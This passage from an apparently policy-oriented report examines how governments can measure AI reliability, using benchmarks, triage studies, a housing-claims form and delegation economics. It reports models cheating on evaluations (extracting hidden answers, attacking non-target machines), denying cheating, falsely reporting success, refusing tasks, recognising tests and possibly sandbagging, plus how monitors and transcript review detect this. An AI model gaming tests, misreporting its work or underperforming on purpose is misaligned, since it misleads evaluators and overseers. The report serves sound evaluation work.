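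The results on robustness are more worrying. In borderline cases, a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case gave only symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also included normal laboratory results.

Later models differ considerably from one another. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three of them on questions about breathing problems, using reference answers set in advance. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. With only 50 cases, the 95% interval for ChatGPT-5.5's rate of these errors runs from about 3% to 19%.

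A government also needs to know how the existing service performs. In a small test, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health advice service. Both chatbots recommended hospital care for all five emergencies. The NHS checker recommended a call with a nurse for one of them, an acute form of glaucoma. The chatbots did worse on a kidney infection, for which both recommended more urgent care than necessary.

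Health professionals can catch some of a model's errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had AI assistance and 2.0% of those whose officer did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewers found no sign of harm from the AI, but any benefit was probably modest. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. Supervising cardiologists caught most of them, so with supervision, fewer than 6.5% of responses would reach patients with these errors.

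### Law, benefits and tax

In 2024, New York City's official chatbot gave businesses advice that would have led them to break the law. The incident shows that such errors can happen, but estimating how often they happen would require a count of all the questions people asked. Rabanser and colleagues, who cite the incident, believe that asking the chatbot the same questions repeatedly and checking its confidence would have exposed the problem before launch. This is plausible, but they reached that view after the incident and did not test the chatbot.

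Insurance claims are the tasks most similar to benefits work in Li and colleagues' benchmark. An agent has to check the policy, collect missing facts from the customer and update the right record. The benchmark scored agents using a fixed set of checks on the final records and had no human comparison group. On 100 car insurance tasks, the 14 standard models succeeded in 33% of attempts on average, compared with 59% on retail tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69% in retail and 8% in car insurance, so a council could not infer an agent's reliability on benefit claims from its retail score.

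The type of failure also matters for benefits and tax work. In about 80% of failed attempts across all five kinds of business, the agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes carried on as if the step had worked. In another 10%, the agent changed a record but left it in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting success. In Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. A tax office would therefore need to check the amounts as well as the explanations.

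None of this directly measures legal, benefits or tax advice. A suitable trial would follow Bean and colleagues' design. Members of the public would work through a realistic case using either the AI system or the leaflets, websites and helplines they use now, and experienced officials would score what each participant decided to do.

### Office work and public information

AISI's *AI and the future of work*, published in February 2026, reports an early result on office tasks from the UK government's AI and the Future of Work Unit. In the pilot, researchers randomly assigned four tasks among 500 people recruited through an online platform. Some had access to an AI model released in early 2025, and a control group worked without AI.

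| Task | Quality with AI | Time with AI | Points per minute with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a process | +22% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Drafting technical specifications | +23% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Planning and prioritising work | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Explaining information to others | No clear change | −42% | +102% |
| Average of all four | +25% | No clear change | +61% |

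AISI calls these results preliminary because the sample was small. The tasks are common in government offices, but the participants were not civil servants working with their own files and rules. An AI grader scored the answers, and it agreed least with human graders on the planning task, so noisy scores may have hidden an improvement there. The pilot measured average quality and speed. A department's average could rise by 25% while its worst mistakes became worse, and the published results do not include the severity of errors.

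Governments also have an interest in where citizens get political information, and AISI has observed growing use of AI for researching political issues. In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* (2025), AISI found that chatbots increased people's political knowledge almost as much as web search did. Web search is a sensible comparison because many people would otherwise use it. But even if the average gains are equal, a popular chatbot that gave the wrong registration deadline could mislead many voters in the same week.

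### A reporting form for one kind of work

An office could put these measures on one page for each kind of work. The example below uses invented figures for an agent that drafts decisions on housing claims.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide eligibility and weekly amount from a full application file |
| Users | Caseworkers, who approve each decision before it takes effect |
| Comparison | Caseworkers without AI, on the same files: 6% wrong |
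| Error rate | 14 of 200 claims wrong, or 7% (95% interval 4% to 11%) |
| Worst errors | Two eligible families refused. No payments to the wrong person, so the true rate is probably below 1.5% |
| Consistency | Five runs per claim: right every time on 176, wrong every time on 6, mixed on 18 |
| Rewording | 11% wrong after rewording the tenants' letters |
| Confidence | 4% wrong among decisions with stated confidence above 90% |
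| Date and version | 2 to 6 November 2026, with the exact model version, instructions, tools and token budget |

The entry for users matters because the results would not apply to tenants who ask the agent for advice themselves. The six claims that the agent gets wrong every time deserve a close look, because if all six come from students, the agent is probably making the same error in each and will repeat it across the whole caseload.

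The office has to fill in the form again whenever the supplier changes the model, even if the supplier says the new version is better. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of attempts, compared with 65% for the older GPT-5.4. On car insurance, the rates were 47% and 63%. A council that had approved GPT-5.4 for similar work and accepted an automatic upgrade would have received a less reliable agent.

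Even if the error rate is unchanged, the new version may make different errors. Suppose it also gets 14 of the 200 claims wrong, but the old version decided ten of those 14 correctly. Caseworkers who have learned to double-check students' claims would now be checking the wrong ones. The office should run both versions on the same files and list every decision that changed. To do this, it needs a contract that guarantees notice of updates and keeps the old version available during the test. If the supplier switches versions without warning, the old form no longer describes the agent in use, and caseworkers should decide claims themselves until the office has tested the new version.

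## What can make the measurements wrong?

The agent on that form decided 14 of 200 housing claims wrongly. Because of chance in a sample that size, its true error rate could be anywhere between 4% and 11%. The office can narrow that range by testing more claims, but this won't correct a faulty test. If the caseworkers' decisions on the 200 claims were in the agent's training data, it will look more capable than it is. If caseworkers decided some of the claims wrongly, the test will count some of the agent's correct answers as errors.

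If a score is too high, a council that relies on it may buy an agent that fails. When a test measures hacking or biological weapons capabilities, a score that is too low can do more damage, because the government will prepare too late.

### Why scores come out too high

AI models learn from enormous collections of text and code, much of it from the public web. If that material includes a test's questions and answers, a problem researchers call contamination, a model can reproduce a solution without working it out.

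SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024, was especially vulnerable to contamination. For each problem, the model receives a fault report from one of 12 open-source projects and the code as it stood at the time, and must write a repair that passes tests it cannot see. But the projects' own repairs are public. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, varying its approach over 15 turns. All three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem in at least some cases. In one case, Gemini needed only the problem's ID. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added to the scores.

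Evaluators can check for contamination by withholding some test items from developers and comparing scores on the shared and withheld items. Epoch AI does this with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4, the hardest part, but not the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the withheld ones, the opposite of what a leak would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the shared problems and 42% of the withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. If even a 30-point gap can be due to chance, this check can detect only very large leaks.

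A housing office has an advantage over Epoch AI because tenants submit new claims every week, and a model cannot have learned the outcome of a claim that a caseworker decided after the model's training ended. The office still has to send the text of each claim to the supplier to run the test, so it needs a contract that forbids the supplier from keeping the text or training on it. It should also replace the claims regularly.

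A model can also score points by exploiting the test. METR counts it as cheating when a model uses a bug in the test environment or a method that the task forbids. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

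| How METR counted runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

At a doubling time of four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 18 months of progress. METR does not consider any of the three values robust. Counting the runs as failures may understate Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Leaving them out gave METR no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models.

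An office in this position should publish all three values and the share of runs affected. A council choosing an agent should use the lowest value, because an agent that passes by cheating has not processed the claim.

Other companies' models cheat too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it examined in its cyber evaluations tried to cheat. In these evaluations, a model has to hack into a simulated system, within set rules, to find a hidden string of characters. Some models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, or probed the test software for the answer. According to The Decoder, the share of runs with a cheating attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat.

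Those figures are probably too low, because AISI's automated monitor may miss some cheating attempts. But an attempt raises a score only if it works and nobody notices. Before AISI publishes a capability result, it manually reviews transcripts, the logs of everything an agent wrote and did. AISI believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results, though it cannot be certain.

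Asking a model about cheating afterwards is a poor substitute for reading the transcript. AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning models write as they work is also unreliable evidence. It often did not mention the cheating, though in some runs a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway.

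Reviewing transcripts takes a lot of time. If a model cheats successfully in 1% of runs, reviewers have to read about 300 randomly chosen transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Starting with successful runs on the hardest tasks works better, because undetected cheating there would change the conclusions most. Automated monitors can check more transcripts, but AISI warns that both monitors and manual review may become less effective as models find subtler ways to cheat.

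Scores are also too high when a test leaves out the difficulties of the real job. Adding hazards to ordinary tasks, as described earlier, halved the success rate of the strongest models. A housing office can reduce this error by drawing its test claims at random from the whole caseload, including illegible ones. It can then run the agent alongside caseworkers for a few months, recording the agent's decisions without acting on them. Even this trial won't show how people behave once the decisions take effect. Applicants may learn which wording gets a claim approved, and caseworkers may stop checking the agent's decisions.

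### Why scores come out too low

A small token budget, a poor scaffold or a technical fault can hide much of what a model can do. Epoch AI's scaffold kept timing out during tests of GPT-5.2 Pro, so its staff ran the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems manually on the ChatGPT website. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model scored 31%, up from the previous record of 19%. If Epoch AI had counted the timeouts as failures, it might have missed the record.

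Transcript review helps here as well. In an early case study, AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts in which nine models attempted 71 hacking exercises ten times each. One model refused in at least 30% of its attempts, usually by submitting an apology as its answer. It called the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI could not tell from the score whether the model could solve the tasks it had refused. Some other models gave up partway and asked a nonexistent user for help. Two more barely used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to high.

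Once evaluators know about such problems, they can reword the instructions or change the scaffold and run the test again. But they can never be sure they have found the best setup. For a dangerous capability, an office should therefore present the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Some tests reject correct answers. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. One test required a specific function name that was not in the problem description. Another problem described one fault, but its tests also checked for fixes to two others.

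The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 struggled with them. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that failed those 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the faulty tests may explain part of this apparent slowdown.

Contamination could raise scores on the same faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced the parameter. The benchmark score therefore combined errors in opposite directions, and readers cannot tell from the total which was larger.

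OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete repairs pass. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

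McFadyen and colleagues used SWE-Bench Pro in their study of token budgets. They compared results on the same tasks at every budget, so the broken tasks matter less to their study than to someone who reads a score of 80% as the share of programming work a model can do. But if a test rejects every correct answer, extra tokens will seem less useful than they are.

Audits find broken tasks, but they are laborious and incomplete. On SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. A housing office could ask two experienced caseworkers to decide every test claim independently and have a third examine any they disagree on. Dropping the disputed claims instead would remove many of the hardest cases and make the agent look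 better than it is.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. There is good evidence that models can do the first. METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. In April 2026, AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated test environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

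The main concern for capability tests is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. In December 2025, AISI reported that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but that there was no evidence yet of a model trying to do so unprompted. METR's June 2026 account of Sol mentions cheating and concealed misbehaviour, but not sandbagging. These findings are only mildly reassuring, because successful sandbagging would look like ordinary inability. METR would be more worried by a future model with far fewer visible faults, since training might have made it better at avoiding detection.

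An office can make tests harder to recognise by using realistic files and removing its own name from the system. It can also check whether a model does much worse on a dangerous task than on harmless tasks requiring the same skills. Neither method can rule out sandbagging. AISI has compared ten ways of detecting it, and METR thinks evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to establish whether models are evading detection.

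### How soon a test wears out

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems, the hardest of which can take a specialist several days. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-5.2 Pro later reached 31% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra, which matches 40 of the 41 problems then in the unpublished set. Astra soon solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

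Part of the final jump probably came from fixes to the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. In June, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38% before these fixes, with 18 correct answers. If all 18 were among the roughly 31 sound problems, it had solved nearly 60% of those. A chart that connected GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% to Astra's 98% would therefore exaggerate how much the models had improved.

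Epoch AI had corrected two earlier errors in a way that preserved the comparison. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch AI regraded stored answers to one problem after finding a fault in its grader. For another problem, which had a faulty description, it reran every model that had scored over 10% on the tier. An office that keeps all its agents' answers can likewise regrade them to correct past results.

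An office that tested models every quarter would have had only about five useful readings from Tier 4. It should start work on a replacement as soon as it introduces a test, and test the same models on both the old and new versions at least twice before retiring the old one. Otherwise it will not know whether a change in the trend comes from the models or from the new questions.

Epoch AI has since introduced a much harder test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), which consists of 68 mathematical problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Nobody had published solutions, so none could have been in the training data, and Lean leaves little room for argument about whether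 a proof is valid. But once somebody publishes a solution, later models may have trained on it, and the test cannot rank the four systems that scored zero. A monitoring office needs tasks at several levels of difficulty so that it can distinguish between today's models and still do so with next year's.

### Does a better protocol lead to better laboratory work?

A test with none of these faults can still be a poor guide to real effects. AISI's trends report describes a study in which people without a scientific background wrote protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI scores such protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. It has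 also verified selected protocols in a laboratory.

An odds ratio of 4.7 is easy to misread as meaning that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, it would imply about 54% in the AI group, which would still be a large effect but is 2.7 times the success rate.

A randomised laboratory trial with 153 participants tested whether mid-2025 AI models also help novices carry out the practical work. It found no significant difference on its main outcome between people with and without AI assistance.

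Both findings can be true, because writing a protocol is only part of the job. Suppose a novice must also complete five practical steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and AI helps with none of them. One novice in 32 would complete all five. Raising the share of feasible protocols from 20% to 54% would then raise overall success from about 0.6% to 1.7%. In two groups of 76 people, the average number of successes would be 0.5 and 1.3, a difference too small for a trial of that size to detect.

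The trial may also have missed a larger benefit. With two groups of 76, a doubling of the success rate from 10% to 20% would not be statistically significant more than half the time. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference. Still, the result suggests that a government should not treat 4.7 as the factor by which AI increases the number of people who can do the laboratory work.

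Neither study shows what 2026 models can do, because AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025 and the trial used even older ones. Newer models may be better at helping a novice recover from a failed step. AISI had already found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at providing troubleshooting support for laboratory experiments, which suggests that AI can help with more than the protocol. But the main obstacle may be manual skill, which improves with practice and which a better model may do little to teach.

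To find out, a government would have to repeat the trial with current models, more participants and the same main outcome. Laboratory trials are slow, so the models may be out of date by the time the results arrive. The monitoring office could run the cheaper protocol test every quarter and the laboratory trial less often, using the same models in both. After a few rounds, it would start to see whether a rise in protocol scores predicts a rise in laboratory success.

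## When does it become plausible to hand a new kind of work to AI?

A council whose AI agent scores well on past housing claims still has to decide how much of the job to hand over and who will check the results, just as a novice with a feasible protocol still has to do the laboratory work.

### Four levels of delegation

The levels differ in when a person sees the agent's work:

- The AI suggests. The agent drafts a decision, and a caseworker decides the claim and enters the result.
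- The AI acts after approval. A caseworker reads the draft and approves it, and the agent then updates the record and sends the letter.
- The AI acts with later review. The agent decides claims immediately, and caseworkers look at some or all of them afterwards.
- The AI acts unreviewed. Nobody looks at a decision unless the tenant complains.

The biggest step is from approval to later review, because a mistake can then reach a tenant before anyone at the council has seen it. A council can also use different levels for different decisions. It might let the agent grant simple claims with later review but require approval for every refusal, since a family could lose its home if a claim is wrongly refused.

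A longer time horizon doesn't by itself raise the level of delegation, because an agent can work alone for hours and still have no authority to act without a person's approval. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, distinguish three generations of AI coding tools. The first suggests code as the programmer types, the second consists of agents that write and edit code alongside the programmer, and the third consists of agents that complete a task unsupervised. But even the third kind produces a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a person has to review before they become part of the software.

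An agent's official level of autonomy may also differ from its real one. If a caseworker approves 300 of the agent's decisions in an eight-hour day, each gets about a minute and a half. A monitoring office can test how well this review works by mixing old claims with known errors into a practice batch. If caseworkers catch only 5 of 50 errors, the agent is close to acting without review.

### Six conditions to watch together

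Handing over a new kind of work becomes plausible when six conditions hold:

1. The task fits the agent's time horizon in that field, at the success rate the work requires.
2. The agent is reliable enough, which includes its consistency and its worst errors as well as its average.
3. Tools exist for every step, and the agent has access to them.
4. The agent costs less than the alternative, after counting failed attempts, checks and the damage from errors.
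5. Someone can check the results for much less than it would cost to redo the work.
6. Someone can undo the errors before they do serious harm.

How much each condition matters depends on the level of delegation. An agent that only suggests decisions needs no tool for sending letters, and the caseworker can discard its mistakes. An agent that acts unreviewed has to be very reliable, or its errors have to be easy to undo. Some conditions can make up for others. For example, an easy and effective check makes a mediocre error rate tolerable, but reliability can't make up for an agent's lack of access to the income records.

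An office should therefore record whether each of the six conditions holds for each kind of work, and concentrate on those that do not yet hold. If five hold and the sixth is quickly getting closer, delegation may be near even if headline scores have barely moved. The law or the staff may still prevent delegation.

### Which condition comes last?

Nobody appears to have measured this across many kinds of work, but the evidence on individual conditions supports some guesses.

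In software, the constraint on handing work to AI is often checking it. Agents already write code cheaply, the tools exist, and programmers can usually reverse a faulty change. Human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic as its model Claude generates more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

In benefits work, tool access and reliability on unusual cases are more likely to be the last requirements met. A caseworker can check a draft against the payslips in a few minutes, but the agent may have no direct connection to old record systems, and in computer-use tests, agents tend to guess when information is missing. Once those problems are solved, appeals may become the main obstacle, because backdating a wrongly refused payment doesn't undo an eviction the refusal led to.

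Advice to the public is hard to check because the person asking usually cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Translation can have the same problem. A council might get a leaflet translated for pennies into a language that none of its staff read, then have to pay a translator to check it. With payments, the last condition to be met is usually the ability to undo errors, especially if the money is sent in cryptocurrency.

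It may be a long time before AI can handle tasks as long as major research projects and policy advice. Ways to check that work may also come late, since it can take months to find out whether a recommendation was good. For home care, the missing tools are robots that can lift and wash people safely.

### What a check is worth

The following figures are invented. A caseworker's decision costs £20, and 3% of the decisions are wrong. An agent's decision costs £1, and 6% are wrong. For another £4, a caseworker can check the agent's decision, which halves the errors. The total cost of a decision is

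cost of deciding + cost of checking + error rate × loss per error

| Who decides | Deciding and checking | Errors | Total if an error costs £200 | Total if an error costs £2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | £20 | 3% | £26 | £80 |
| Agent, unchecked | £1 | 6% | £13 | £121 |
| Agent, checked | £5 | 3% | £11 | £65 |

If errors are cheap, the unchecked agent costs half as much as the caseworker. If errors are expensive, the unchecked agent costs the most, and the checked agent costs less than the caseworker. The check saves money once an error costs more than about £133, and the unchecked agent becomes more expensive than the caseworker at about £633.

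Now suppose that an error costs £2,000 and that checking costs £20, because the caseworker has to redo the whole claim. The checked agent then costs £81, slightly more than the caseworker, so the council has no reason to use it. The supplier later changes the agent so that it links every figure in its decision to the relevant line of a payslip, which cuts the cost of checking to £4. Delegation now saves £15 a claim, although the agent's error rate has not changed. An office that tracked only the error rate would have missed this shift. It should therefore track the cost of checking just as closely, by timing caseworkers as they review the agent's decisions.

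It also has to measure how many errors the check catches. If caseworkers catch only a tenth of them, as they did in the practice batch above, 5.4% of the decisions are still wrong and the total rises from £65 to £113. To beat the caseworker's £80, caseworkers have to catch at least three in every eight errors.

The table leaves out the option of checking the caseworkers' work. If the same £4 check also halved their errors, their total cost would be £54 when an error costs £2,000, which is less than the checked agent's total. A finance department that compared the agent only with the current process would miss this.

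The loss in the formula also depends on whose losses are counted. A wrongly refused tenant may lose £2,000, while the council pays £200 to handle the appeal. If the council counts only its own costs, the check saves just £2 a claim. If checking cost more than £6 a claim, the council would save money by dropping the check, but tenants would bear most of the damage.

### Why harmful delegation can come first

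A criminal bears even less of the loss. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a telephone scam brings in £500 each time it succeeds. A human caller costs £20 per call and succeeds 3% of the time, so the average call earns £15 and loses £5 overall. An AI caller succeeds only 0.5% of the time but costs 50p per call, so the average call earns £2.50 and makes a £2 profit. After 100,000 AI calls, the fraudster has made £200,000 and 500 people have lost £500 each.

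The scam is profitable when the success rate exceeds the cost of a call divided by the gain from a success. That threshold is 4% for the human caller and 0.1% for the AI. The AI caller hasn't replaced anyone, because the scam wasn't worth running before.

The six conditions are all easier for this fraudster to meet:

- Each call is short, so it fits even a modest time horizon.
- A 99.5% failure rate is acceptable.
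- The tools are ordinary ones for making calls and requesting payments, and developers have published many more payment tools since 2025.
- The alternative is a human caller at 40 times the price.
- Checking is free, because the money either arrives or does not.
- The last condition is reversed. The fraudster benefits if nobody can undo the payment.

He can therefore go straight to unreviewed action while a council is still writing its procurement rules.

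The argument is weaker where a failure sets the offender back further. Someone breaking into a bank's network may lose access after one clumsy step, and a failed laboratory experiment can waste weeks and scarce materials. These offenders need reliability too, so they may delegate later than the bank does. Safeguards can also make failure more expensive. If each failed call in the example carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing phone numbers and accounts that had cost £3,000 to set up, the expected loss of about £3 a call would wipe out the profit.

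For crimes that are cheap to attempt and easy to repeat, a monitoring office should raise an alert at a much lower success rate than a council would accept for its own work, and should track the cost per success. A fraud squad may need to worry about a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time, while a housing office may have no use for the same model until it succeeds 95% of the time.

### What the OECD's measures can signal

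An office cannot run detailed tests for every occupation, so it needs a way to decide where to look first. In June 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators. They compare AI with human abilities on nine scales: language, creativity, problem solving, social skills, learning and memory, critical thinking (including about one's own reasoning), vision, robotics, and handling objects.

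Each scale has five levels, and the top level is equivalent to full human ability. To qualify for a level, AI systems must accurately and consistently do what that level describes. More than 50 experts helped develop the scales, and they placed the AI systems of the time between levels 2 and 3.

*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares these ratings with what occupations require to produce an AI Capability Gap index. A smaller gap means that current AI is closer to the abilities an occupation needs. The index covers roughly 900 occupations, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026). The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for occupations that depend on judgement in context, understanding other people, complex decisions and responsibility. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*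 identifies office and administrative support as the group with the smallest gap.

An office can use the measure to decide where to start testing and to see which ability the gap is in. Some occupations are more exposed to language systems and others to robotics or machine vision. The OECD designed the measure to cover the next 5 to 10 years, which suits decisions about training and education.

The index is much less useful for timing because it mainly covers the first two of the six conditions, and only roughly. It doesn't cover whether an agent can reach the income records, what a decision costs, or whether anyone can check and undo it. The OECD cautions that actual effects will depend on adoption, regulation, organisational change and social choice, although InvestmentNews described the result as showing which workers face the most immediate risk of displacement.

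The scales are also coarse. Because they have only five levels, AI could improve a great deal between editions without changing level. The OECD language scale combines six dimensions, including speech and text, the number of languages, and the ability to reason, so a single rating cannot show whether an agent understands a tenant's handwritten letter in Somali. Occupations also combine different tasks. A housing caseworker copies figures from payslips, which is close to what current AI can do, but also decides whether a frightened tenant is telling the truth, which is still beyond it. Lists of occupations also leave out telephone fraud.

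Anthropic's *Economic Research* analyzed records of how people use Claude and found that the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and that accounting for success rates changes estimates of how exposed jobs are to AI. These records are biased, however, because people mostly bring tasks they expect the model to manage. An office could build on the OECD index by using it to choose twenty occupations, then testing AI on real files from each to measure its success rate, the time needed to check its work, and the cost.

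### Anthropic's own delegation

AI companies delegate more of their work to AI than almost anyone else, so they offer an early test of the six conditions. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. At level 5, it works autonomously, with little or no human involvement.

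Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so at least 64% was at level 3, where people still direct the work closely. Because a person still approves the output at level 4, most of the work that Claude "leads" probably counts as acting after approval.

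Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based its self-ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. It also acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Epoch AI called its own ratings "quite subjective". Also, if Claude was just short of leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all across the boundary to level 4 by August.

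Even so, given the six conditions, we would expect rapid delegation here. Programs can check much of the work, engineers can reverse most changes, the tools already exist, and expert staff can review the results. A housing office has few of these advantages, so the 26% figure at Anthropic is weak evidence of how soon councils will delegate.

There is some outside evidence that the delegated work has had an effect. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. These figures come from Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its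 own successors). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning.

### More code, but few more releases

In their main study, Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI to check that the method itself was not producing the effect.

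Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (recorded sets of changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases (the finished versions that users install).

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model, in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for human effort. If the two carry equal weight (an assumption for illustration), the output of one stage is

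Y = [½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

X is the amount of incoming code and H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, but unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because people still have to review the code. If an AI agent drafted ten times as many housing decisions and the same caseworkers had to approve them, most of the drafts would wait in a queue.

The pattern continues after release. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data cannot show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, so a bank could be rebuilding its payment system with agents without affecting any of these figures.

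An earlier study, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), found a similar gap. Its researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in the programming language Python and ran it on over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. The 3.6% is not comparable with Demirer and colleagues' 180% rise in commits, which applies to people who adopted the tools and includes the newer agents.

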